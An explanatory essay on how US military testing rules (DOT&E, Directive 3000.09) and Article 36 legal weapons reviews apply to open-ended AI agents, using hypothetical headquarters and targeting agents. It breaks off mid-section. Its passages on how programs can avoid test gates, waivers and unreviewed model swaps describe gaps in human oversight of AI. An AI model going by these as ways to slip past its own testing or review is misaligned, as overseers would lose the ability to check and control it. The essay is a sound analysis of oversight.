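# Military testing and weapons review as a brake on general-purpose AI agents

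## How militaries test and review weapons, and why AI agents are a problem for them

Before a modern military fields a new weapon, engineers and soldiers normally test whether it works, and government lawyers review whether international law permits its use. Both procedures grew up around guns, missiles and aircraft, whose makers can specify in advance what the machine is supposed to do. But armed forces are now buying AI agents, software that takes a goal and works out its own steps toward it. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the government's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. In its announcement, the department committed to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026,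 *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*). Researchers and officials disagree about whether anyone can keep such a promise and what happens to the agents if nobody can.

### Testing

The technical work of gathering and judging evidence that a system meets its specification and does what its users need is called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing produces data about how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. Richard and colleagues separate both from the decision to field the system. That decision usually belongs to an authority outside the test organization and also depends on operational need, cost and schedule.

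Verification checks a system against its written specification, while validation checks it against the job its users have to do. A system can pass one and fail the other because the specification may be wrong.

The specification for a hypothetical cruise missile calls for a range of 900 kilometers, a target set of radar sites, bunkers and command posts, and a 75 percent probability of hitting and destroying its target. Testers verify the missile by flying it 900 kilometers at such targets and counting the hits. They validate it by finding out whether aircrews can use it on the missions they would actually fly. For example, they check whether it still finds the target when an enemy jams satellite navigation, or whether a crew under pressure can program it correctly. The missile could meet its whole specification and still be of little use if enemy fighters keep the bombers 1,200 kilometers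 from their targets.

Militaries split this work into two stages. In developmental testing, during design, the developer or government engineers working with the developer look for faults and check that the system meets its specification. In operational testing, typical military users operate the system under realistic conditions, and evaluators judge whether it works in its intended use. Most verification therefore happens in developmental testing and most validation in operational testing. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the director's office) oversees the operational stage independently of the programs that build weapons. Besides a pass or fail, an operational test produces a description of how performance changes with conditions and threats. DOT&E (2015) argued that this description is the useful product because no system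 performs perfectly in all conditions, and that without adequate operational testing the office would often not have known in which conditions a system was effective.

Lockheed Martin counted 20 successes in 21 operational test flights of the extended-range version of its Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, a stealthy American cruise missile, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In the magazine's *JASSM Success*, an Air Force spokesman gave an unofficial score of 15 out of 16 for a separate series of flights with the standard version. The remaining missile failed to detonate.

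Twenty-one flights can provide fairly strong evidence of a missile's reliability. If its true success rate were only 75 percent, 21 independent flights would produce 20 or more successes about 2 percent of the time. Testers who see 20 successes can therefore be fairly confident that the missile clears a 75 percent requirement. This inference depends on the flights fairly representing the conditions the missile will meet in war. Testers can meet that condition for a missile. Lockheed Martin said its flights took place "in all of the operational flight modes at the full range of release conditions". That claim is meaningful because testers can list the flight modes and measure the release conditions.

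The same approach works for simple kinds of AI. To test a program that picks out tanks in aerial photographs, for example, testers show it photographs that the developer has never seen and count the correct answers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to use an independent data set that shares no items with the training data and to withhold it from the developer. It lists measures such as precision (the share of the program's "tank" labels that are right) and recall (the share of the real tanks that it finds). As issued in December 2024, however, the manual does not apply to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code and images. The Pentagon deferred that to an update once test procedures mature. Its office for developmental testing concedes, in the Department of Defense's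 *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

### Legal review

In a legal weapons review, a state's lawyers determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, in some or all circumstances. For most states the duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright and whether it is of a kind that causes needless suffering. They also ask whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, since the law forbids weapons that by their nature strike soldiers and civilians alike.

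Testing measures how well a weapon works, while a legal review judges whether it is lawful, so a weapon can do well in one and badly in the other. A 1995 protocol forbids the use of lasers designed to blind enemy soldiers permanently, even if they work perfectly. A missile that often fails to leave its launcher may be lawful but useless. The review still depends on testing, because lawyers need to know how accurate a weapon is and how it fails before they can tell whether a user can aim it at a military target. They get much of that information from testers, so they have less evidence to judge when testers cannot describe a system's behavior.

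### General-purpose models, agents and narrow autonomous weapons

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many tasks, such as summarizing documents, writing code or drafting plans, without being built specifically for any of them. Developers get this breadth by training the model on very large and varied data. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

An open-ended agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps and lets the model choose its own tools and information. Richard and colleagues describe the agent as the model plus the software around it: a memory, a set of tools such as search functions and databases, and a control loop. The loop returns the result of each step to the model, which then selects the next step. The sequence of steps, tool uses and intermediate results is the agent's trajectory. In service, the agent becomes part of a larger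 system that includes human operators and often other agents, to which it may delegate parts of the task.

Such agents can already do long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company had a system that could do clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

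The agents' ability is uneven, though. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at about three quarters of the harder coding tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Models seem particularly weak at work that calls for judgment, which makes up much of the work in a military headquarters. METR staff asked models to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research and, by Faisal's account, judged none of the results good enough. The unevenness also complicates testing, because success at one task is weak evidence about how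 an agent will do at a similar one.

Autonomy alone does not make a weapon hard to test. US policy counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The Israeli Harpy arguably met that definition in the early 1990s, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. It needs no operator after launch, but what it does can be described in one sentence, and testers can check that description. They can set up radars that it should attack alongside transmitters that it should ignore, vary the terrain and weather, and record how often it responds correctly.

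The US definition depends on who selects the target, not on how many different things a system can do. The Harpy has a very narrow range of behavior, while an agent that only writes recommendations for a human to approve has an enormous range but little autonomy in the policy's sense. The Pentagon's categories do not fit such an agent well. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI systems that work beside human staff to plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where such use would fall.

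### An agent in a headquarters

One example, adapted from a scenario by Richard and colleagues, is an agent in a military campaign's headquarters. The agent reads incoming reports and queries logistics and readiness databases to track each unit's location and condition. When a unit finishes its task, takes losses or arrives from elsewhere, the agent proposes reassigning units without waiting for a request. The commander accepts or rejects each proposal, and the agent cannot fire anything. In military terms it is a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends decisions but does not itself release a weapon.

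A cruise missile will fly to its coordinates and explode, with a known probability of success. The Harpy will attack the radars that it detects. The headquarters agent will propose reassignments, but a commander learns almost nothing from that description. One reassignment might move a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another might take away the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, and leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. The agent's proposal depends on which databases it chose to query, what they contained that morning and what it has kept in memory from earlier weeks, and two runs from the same starting point can end in different plans.

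An agent that picks one of ten possible queries at each of twenty steps can follow a hundred billion billion different sequences. Testing can still work when the possibilities are endless, as they are for a missile's flight path. Two missiles released under nearly the same conditions will nearly always land close together, so a few test flights can represent many. But a single different query early in an agent's run can lead to a different plan, so a tester has much less reason to think that the trials she ran resemble the ones she didn't.

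This case against the usual methods is so far mostly theoretical. Richard and colleagues based it on 240 documented testing practices, mainly American, British and NATO, and on the known properties of agents. They did not run a military agent through a test program, and they acknowledge that classified programs may have addressed some of the gaps.

### Four views of what follows

Some observers expect the rules to hold open-ended agents back, because testers and lawyers need evidence that nobody can yet produce for such systems and will refuse or delay approval without it. Others expect the rules to adapt. They think testers will stop trying to describe an agent's behavior in general and will approve it for a stated set of tasks, data and conditions, with separate software to block anything else. A third group expects the rules mostly to miss general-purpose AI, because the heaviest duties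 fall on weapons and formal purchasing programs, while agents enter armed forces as office software and planning aids. A fourth group thinks rivalry matters most, and expects governments that fear falling behind an adversary to shorten, waive or rewrite any rules that slow them down.

More than one of these views could be true at once, for different systems or countries. They differ on how well an agent's test results predict its behavior in service, whether limits on its tasks and tools can make up for what the tests miss, and whether the duties to test and review cover software that makes recommendations but never fires a weapon. They also differ on how institutions behave: whether a bad test report or an unfavorable legal opinion changes what a military fields when its commanders want the system, how easily officials can waive the requirements, and whether armed forces lower their standards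 when they believe a rival has done so.

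## The view that acquisition testing will hold agents back

People who expect testing to hold open-ended agents back point out that an American program must show that a major weapon works before fielding it, and that officials who did not build the weapon judge the evidence. If nobody knows how to produce such evidence for an agent, the program stalls, even if everyone in the Pentagon is enthusiastic about AI. If an agent were approved on thin evidence, commanders would still have their own reasons to leave it switched off.

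Congress increased its demands for independent evidence over several decades. In 1971 it required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress, according to the National Academies. The Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign operational testing to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

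The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has some protection from the people whose weapons the office evaluates. Under section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the President appoints a civilian to the post with the Senate's consent. The President can dismiss the director but must explain the dismissal to both houses of Congress. The section also gives the director access to the services' test records and requires the director to report to Congress each year. The director can only advise on developmental testing.

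### The gates for a major weapon program

Two more sections of title 10, both listed in DOT&E's *Legislation*, govern the tests themselves. Section 4171, which older writing cites as section 2399, covers operational testing. Section 4172 requires tests of how well a system withstands enemy fire (survivability) and how well it destroys its target (lethality). Both sections apply to major programs, a category that depends mainly on cost. The hypothetical cruise missile with the 900-kilometer range would face the requirements in roughly the following order.

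The program manager first writes a test plan, which states what the missile must do and how tests will show whether it does. Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars operational tests of a major program until DOT&E has approved the plans and their funding in writing. DOT&E also decides how many missiles the program must buy for the tests, so a service cannot save money by testing only two.

Early missiles then go through developmental tests. Next, the factory starts low-rate initial production, a limited run before the main order. Under section 4231 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, one purpose of that run is to supply the operational tests with missiles that match those the factory will eventually build.

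The service's test agency hands these missiles to ordinary aircrews for the operational tests. The maker's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat, and the maker has no say in the criteria for judging the results. Computer simulation cannot replace the flights, because section 4171 does not count an assessment based only on modeling as an operational test.

DOT&E then reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the missile is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary of Defense may attach comments but cannot change the report before it goes to Congress. The department may not make the final decision to move to full-rate production until the defense committees have the report.

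The law requires a finished test and a delivered report, but the report need not be favorable. A Secretary can order full production of a missile that DOT&E considers unsuitable, although Congress will have the report when it votes on funding. The department can also deploy the missile in a war before the production decision. In that case DOT&E must report as soon as practicable, which may be after the first missiles have been fired in combat. The requirement therefore restricts how many missiles the Pentagon buys more tightly than whether it uses them, and its effect depends on how Congress and commanders respond to bad reports.

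### How testers are supposed to handle AI

If the missile used AI to recognize its targets, DoD Manual 5000.101, the 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, would add a good deal to this sequence. Besides the withheld data set, the Department of Defense requires the program to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The withheld data must include examples unlike any in training, to show whether the software still works when conditions change, and must allow for faulty inputs. Testers must also attack the system, for instance by corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

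Much of the manual concerns the people who use the system. Testers assess how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it normally performs well. They also assess whether users notice unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm. The test team must record "emergent" behavior, which nobody programmed and which arises from interactions between the system's parts. After fielding, the program must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests. Testers are to support ways of switching the system off or returning it to an earlier version.

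These requirements apply whichever acquisition pathway a program follows, and programs on DOT&E's oversight list need DOT&E's approval for any exception. But the manual excludes generative AI, so an agent built on a language model has no AI-specific procedure to follow. The general duty to test still applies, because it comes from other rules, but people can interpret the exclusion in opposite ways. A cautious DOT&E could refuse to approve an agent's test plan because there is no accepted method for judging whether the plan is adequate. A program manager in a hurry could point out that the manual sets no requirements for such an agent. The view that testing will hold agents back is right only if the cautious interpretation prevails.

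### The directive on autonomous weapons

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) imposes further requirements on weapons that choose their own targets and on semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, whatever their acquisition pathway and whether or not DOT&E oversees them.

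The tests must show that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behavior to defeat it. For a weapon like the Harpy, the Israeli drone that dives into radars, testing against radars that transmit steadily would not be enough, because a competent enemy would switch its radars off when the drone approached or scatter cheap decoys around them.

The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator. A Harpy that found no radar in its assigned valley could not move on to the next one.

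When the developer changes a weapon after its initial operational test, testers have to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. They must also test each new operating state separately. An update that let the drone attack ships' radars, for example, would require tests at sea.

Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before fielding, it needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Vice Chairman. In the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment over the use of force and that the program has a plan for realistic tests. The second review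 requires test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a system for monitoring the weapon in service. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings sends the weapon back for new approvals. The directive counts any operational use as fielding, so a program cannot avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing:

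- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may be wider than it looks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. His example was a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon, which could open fire on an enemy tank formation it happened to meet, even though tanks usually have people inside.

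The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers both rounds of approval and the checks that go with them, but not the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon that skips the review still has to be tested.

### How often officials have held the senior review

The directive dates from 2012, but in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no program had combined the features that trigger a review, or the department had waived the review for those that had.

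Since 2023 the department has stopped answering questions about which weapons officials have reviewed or approved. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that the Pentagon declined to answer such questions for months. It came closest in August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the process had begun but was not unclassified. The public therefore has no confirmed case of a weapon that passed the review, failed it or received a waiver.

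A review requirement can affect weapons that are never reviewed, because a developer can avoid review by keeping an operator in charge of choosing targets. Just Security describes a similar case, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. The drone therefore operates as a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review. Anduril may have had other reasons, such as technical limits or customers' preferences, and no public evidence shows that the directive drove the choice. If it did, the requirement limited autonomy without a review taking place, but keeping an operator in charge would also let a very capable AI system enter service with less scrutiny.

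### Which requirements the Pentagon can set aside

The difference between statute and policy matters because the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own policies, while only Congress can change a statute.

| Requirement | Basis | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's written approval of the operational test plan | Statute (section 4171) | Congress, which has exempted programs on an alternative pathway |
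| Operational testing before full-rate production | Statute (section 4171) | Congress, with the same exemption |
| Test procedures for AI-enabled systems | Policy (Manual 5000.101) | DOT&E, for programs it oversees |
| Testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Policy (Directive 3000.09) | The department, by revising the directive |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Policy (Directive 3000.09) | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need |

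The policies are already under pressure, since President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 in June 2026. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the senior review into law and add testing criteria. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls the draft's path through Congress uncertain and notes that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

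The statutes have also become less strict. In December 2025 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up an alternative test pathway. The provision, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, exempts programs on this pathway from the master test plan and from the initial operational test that section 4171 otherwise requires. The services must instead collect data continuously and adjust their tests as they learn. DOT&E still has unrestricted access to the raw data and evaluates them independently, but it may no longer require a particular test plan or approve one in advance.

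The change has a reasonable rationale. One large test near the end of development suits a missile whose design has settled, but software may change every few weeks, so a steady flow of data could reveal more about it. However, a director who can only comment on a program has much less power to stop it than one who must approve it.

The alternative pathway may cover many AI agents. The text applies to programs that the Secretary designates and to any program "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after December 18, 2025. That wording seems to include new software programs automatically, although War on the Rocks describes the pathway as available to certain software programs but not guaranteed. The rules may change again, because the Senate's draft defense bill contains a section on improving the pathway, according to Bill Sponsor.

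### Why commanders might refuse

The case for a brake rests partly on the interests of commanders and their troops, who suffer when a weapon fails and so have reason to want good evidence even when no law demands it. In 2003, American Patriot air defense systems mistakenly shot down British and American aircraft. An officer who remembers that will probably want to know how an automated system behaves before putting it near friendly forces.

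Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) made a broader version of this argument in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the planned rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Gallego warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to the United States. An adversary could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego also asks about decision-support systems, since their bad recommendations can get friendly troops killed too.

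This argument is strongest when failures are visible and the people who choose the weapon suffer the consequences. A missile that falls short has clearly missed, and its crew will complain. When a headquarters agent proposes a poor reassignment, the proposal still looks plausible, and if the attack goes badly the commander may blame the enemy or the weather. Some of the harm also falls on other people. Losing a base in a host country would hurt the whole American military, but a commander who needs faster planning this week might still accept the risk.

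Self-interest can also lead commanders to accept weaker evidence, since one who expects to lose without a new system may prefer an unreliable one to none. Directive 3000.09 allows for such trade-offs, defining the task as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. Commanders have good reason to demand evidence, but how much they demand will depend on how badly they want the system.

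### The headquarters agent at the gates

Suppose the Army buys the headquarters agent, which proposes moving units between tasks, as a major program under the traditional rules with DOT&E oversight.

The agent would probably stall at the test plan, which DOT&E has to approve as adequate. An adequate plan normally defines the range of situations the system will face and how its actions will be scored. Testers can score a program that labels tanks because each photograph has a right answer, but a proposal to move a maintenance unit has none, and experienced officers may disagree about it. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, also call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses, but an open-ended agent is appealing because it can take on work that nobody listed in advance.

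Developmental testing would go more smoothly at first. Engineers can check whether the agent reads the readiness database correctly, lists units that do not exist or treats a false report planted by an enemy as true. They can fix many of these faults and test again. Trouble could start when they ask to look inside the model. If they applied the manual's advice on contracts to the agent, they would seek the developer's training data and the model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior), which are an AI company's most valuable secrets.

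In the operational test, a real headquarters staff would use the agent in a field exercise. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one proposal in a hundred contains a dangerous mistake, testers would need about 300 independent proposals, all free of such mistakes. A long exercise might generate that many, but they would share the same enemy, terrain and databases, and the agent's memory would link each one to those before it. They would therefore provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials, and testers might learn little about how the agent would perform in a different campaign.

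DOT&E could still write a report, though it might honestly conclude that the tests were inadequate. Under section 4171, the report covers the items "actually tested", so if the supplier replaced the underlying model a month later, Congress would have a report on an agent the Army no longer used.

The production decision would matter less for the agent than for a missile. Low-rate production limits the damage from a bad missile because building the next thousand takes money and time, but the Army can copy software to every headquarters in a day. The department still could not make the final production decision until DOT&E's report had reached the defense committees, because that rule covers every major program. A separate rule bars programs from leaving low-rate production before initial operational testing is complete, but it covers only weapon systems, and an agent that cannot fire anything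 may not count as one.

Directive 3000.09 would probably not apply to the agent either, because it covers only weapons. If the Army connected the agent to a missile battery and let it pick targets for an officer to approve, the combination would probably be a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs testing but no senior review. It would need review by the three senior officials only if the agent could both choose the targets and launch the missiles.

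The agent's program might also start on the alternative pathway, which is open to new software programs. It would then not need the written approval at which it was most likely to stall. DOT&E could tell Congress that the Army had more confidence in the agent than its data supported, but could not stop the Army from going ahead.

### Programs that never reach a gate

Critics of this view object that a testing requirement applies only to the programs assigned to it. Section 4171, however strict, does not apply to an agent that the Army buys as an office software subscription or adds to a planning tool it already owns. Officials who want the agent quickly can choose the category with the fewest tests, and developers can design their products to fit that category.

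Defenders of the view can reply that the program does not have full control over the assignment. DOT&E can place programs under its oversight even when their cost does not qualify them as major. Directive 3000.09 applies under every acquisition pathway, and an existing weapon modified to become autonomous needs the senior review unless an exemption covers it. An agent may enter the Army as office software, but if someone lets it choose targets and release weapons, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon system and is subject to the rules for such systems. On this account, testing and review are required where a mistake would kill people most directly, and it matters little that an agent for writing memos can be fielded without them.

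The reply is fairly convincing for agents that control weapons, as long as the directive keeps its present form and the Deputy Secretary does not waive the review. It is much weaker for the headquarters agent, which can expose an attacking force without controlling a weapon. That agent may never undergo an independent operational test unless DOT&E or the Army chooses to require one.

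## The view that legal weapons review will hold agents back

An army that fields an agent without an operational test may break its own country's rules. If the agent is part of a new weapon and the country has joined Additional Protocol I, fielding it without a legal review also breaks that treaty. The duty to review weapons could hold agents back even where testing rules don't apply, because lawyers must decide in advance whether a weapon's use would be lawful, and nobody can predict everything an open-ended agent will do.

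### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 is a single sentence requiring a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The drafters did not define the key terms, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) blames this for much of the disagreement about what the article covers.

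The duty falls on the state, which chooses its own reviewers. The article requires at least a formal, standing procedure, according to *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden gave the job to committees, while Australia and the United States gave it to senior military lawyers. Buchan would also accept a temporary committee, or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser, if they understand both the law and the weapon. Buchan doubts that people on a battlefield would have that understanding when the weapon uses complex AI.

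For this purpose, a weapon is anything a force can use to attack. The "means" of warfare also include non-weapon equipment that directly adds to a force's ability to attack. McClelland (2003) gives the example of a mine-clearing vehicle in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. A "method" is a way of using weapons, such as sending drones in swarms. Lawyers disagree about software that only recommends targets, but an agent built into a missile battery would probably count as part of the weapon.

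A weapon is "new" if it is new to the state that wants it. Belgium's armed forces review every weapon that is not yet in their arsenal, according to the ICRC, and Britain reviews foreign equipment even when another government has already reviewed it. A state may also have to treat an old weapon as new after modifying it.

Reviews should begin when a state first studies a weapon. Lawyers would review the hypothetical 900-kilometer missile as a concept, again as a prototype after its first tests, and once more before the state signs a production contract. Starting early can keep a state from spending years on a weapon it cannot legally use. A state that buys a finished weapon needs to do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

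The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a reviewer to do more than approve or reject a weapon. If the law would prohibit every use, the state must not field the weapon. If it would prohibit only some uses, the reviewer can ask for design changes or approve the weapon with restrictions. A shell with a very wide blast might be lawful against tanks in a desert but unlawful against the same tanks in a crowded town.

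States discussed the legality of future weapons long before they agreed to review them. In the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small explosive projectiles, they reserved the right to reach an understanding about later inventions. Sweden and the United States set up national reviews in 1974, the year the conference on the protocol opened. Experts preparing for the negotiations were worried about "the automation of the battlefield", as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Some states proposed an international body to judge new weapons, but the idea lacked wide support. In May 1977 Mexico's delegate presented a related plan, recorded in the Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978). A committee of states would have identified conventional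 weapons that needed bans or restrictions, and special conferences would have negotiated those limits. The final protocol has no such committee and leaves each state to review its own weapons.

### The rules a reviewer applies

A reviewer starts with the bans on particular weapons. These cover poison, chemical and biological weapons, bullets that expand in the body, lasers designed to blind and, for states that have joined the treaty against them, anti-personnel mines. A weapon outside these bans must still satisfy the protocol's general rules against unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons. Many states understand unnecessary suffering as injury out of proportion to the military advantage. The weapon must also not be intended or expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

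Where no rule covers a weapon, the ICRC wants reviewers to consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, which the protocol mentions. Buchan thinks these principles only help lawyers interpret other rules. If they were a separate test, a reviewer might reject a weapon because it lets a machine choose to kill a person, however accurately the machine chooses.

The rule against indiscriminate weapons is probably the one that matters most for agents, since an AI model does not poison or burn anyone. The rules on individual attacks also matter. They require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Commanders normally apply these rules case by case, so a traditional review covers only whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully. If an agent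 picks the targets, somebody has to find out whether its choices would comply with them.

### Why reviewers need a known use and test data

Reviewers assess a weapon in its normal or expected use. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, a state need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier could fire it into a crowd. Without this limit a review would never end, but the limit only helps if the weapon has a fairly definite purpose. The Harpy drone's purpose is to attack enemy radars in an area its operators have chosen, so a lawyer can work out the main ways that might go wrong, such as an attack on a civilian airport's radar.

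The lawyer then needs data. The ICRC lists the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon affects, and whether its users can limit its effects in time and space. It also wants reviewers to have the power to order tests. Suppose the Harpy attacked the wrong transmitter in one test run out of 200 and never attacked outside its search area. With those figures, a lawyer could reasonably conclude, rather than guess, that its users can aim it, and might forbid them to send it near civilian airports.

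Such data are expensive for autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, recommends in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews* that states share information on reviews, partly to cut the cost of testing.

### Why an open-ended agent might fail

The normal use of an open-ended agent is hard to state. A headquarters might use the same agent to schedule fuel deliveries and to rank targets. "Helping the staff" is too vague a description for a lawyer to check against the rules, and a full list of tasks would soon be out of date.

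The agent's behavior depends on the data it can access as well as on its model. If an officer connects it to a database of phone locations, it may start proposing targets on grounds that no tester examined.

Buchan describes several further problems with reviewing AI. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network acts as it does, so a good record of telling soldiers from civilians may be partly luck. The training data may leave out conditions the system will meet in war, and a system that keeps learning may develop new behavior after the tests end. An enemy can deceive the system, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport.

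In Buchan's view, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defense or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the system has no lawful use, in which case the state cannot deploy it. If reviewers consistently applied this standard, few open-ended agents would pass review without tight limits.

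In July 2026 Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, identified four features of military AI that limit what reviews can achieve:

- Breadth: AI is a set of techniques with many military uses. Depending on the use, a review may have to consider human rights law or the law on when states may use force. Whether a use is lawful also depends more on the circumstances than on the design.
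- Constant development: companies increasingly supply AI as a service and keep retraining and updating it, but a review normally happens at a fixed point.
- Doubtful reliability: AI systems can be opaque, perform badly in unfamiliar conditions and suffer from tampering, so reviewers have trouble foreseeing their effects.
- Dependence on industry: companies hold much of the information that reviewers need, and trade secrets, fear of liability or classification may keep it from them.

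Goussac and Liivoja conclude that reviews are essential but insufficient, a milder claim than saying that agents will fail them. They think states can adapt reviews to all four features to some extent. A deeper limit, in their view, is that reviewers apply existing law and cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require.

### A targeting agent with a new model

Suppose an army connects an agent to a missile battery. The agent studies drone video and radio reports, identifies enemy armored vehicles and proposes strikes, and an officer approves or rejects each one. Testers try it on 2,000 recorded scenes. In 40 of them it wrongly proposes striking a civilian vehicle, and 36 of these errors occur at dusk, when it mistakes tractors for armored vehicles. The legal reviewer approves the agent for use in open country and full daylight.

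Eight months later the AI company withdraws the underlying model and supplies a newer one. The missiles, the tools and the officer's job stay the same, but the army's lawyers have to decide whether the army now has a new weapon.

The ICRC would probably require a new review, because its guide covers any weapon that a state modifies after a review. Buchan would require one only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but altering software that defends a state's networks so that it pursues the enemy into enemy networks would. McClelland likewise asks whether an upgrade affects what the weapon can do. The replacement model is harder to classify than these examples because it has the same job as the old one, but the army doesn't know whether it does that job in the same way.

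The army has to repeat the tests to find out. Suppose the new model makes only 20 errors in the 2,000 scenes, half as many as before, but 15 of them occur in daylight, and most involve ambulances. Although the agent has improved on average, its errors in daylight, the only time the army may use it, have risen from 4 to 15. The daylight restriction that made the old version safer now limits the agent to the conditions in which it makes most of its errors.

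The army therefore can't tell whether it needs a new review until it has done much of the work of one. A cautious army would retest after every replacement, but a hurried one could call the change minor because the weapon's purpose is the same, and might not learn about the ambulances until it had hit some. The same question comes up more often with smaller changes. Revised instructions, another database or a few weeks of accumulated memory could each alter the agent's proposals, and no army could hold a full review after every such change.

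### Why reviewers might approve it anyway

The argument that agents will fail review depends on reviewers refusing approval when they lack evidence. Article 36 requires a state to reach a conclusion but does not specify how certain the state must be. A traditional review is also fairly easy to pass, since a weapon only has to be free of any treaty ban and capable of lawful use. Soldiers could surely use the targeting agent lawfully in some settings, so a reviewer might approve it and leave the officer responsible for each strike. An agent's generality may even help it pass, because a reviewer can easily find a lawful use for a tool that has thousands of uses.

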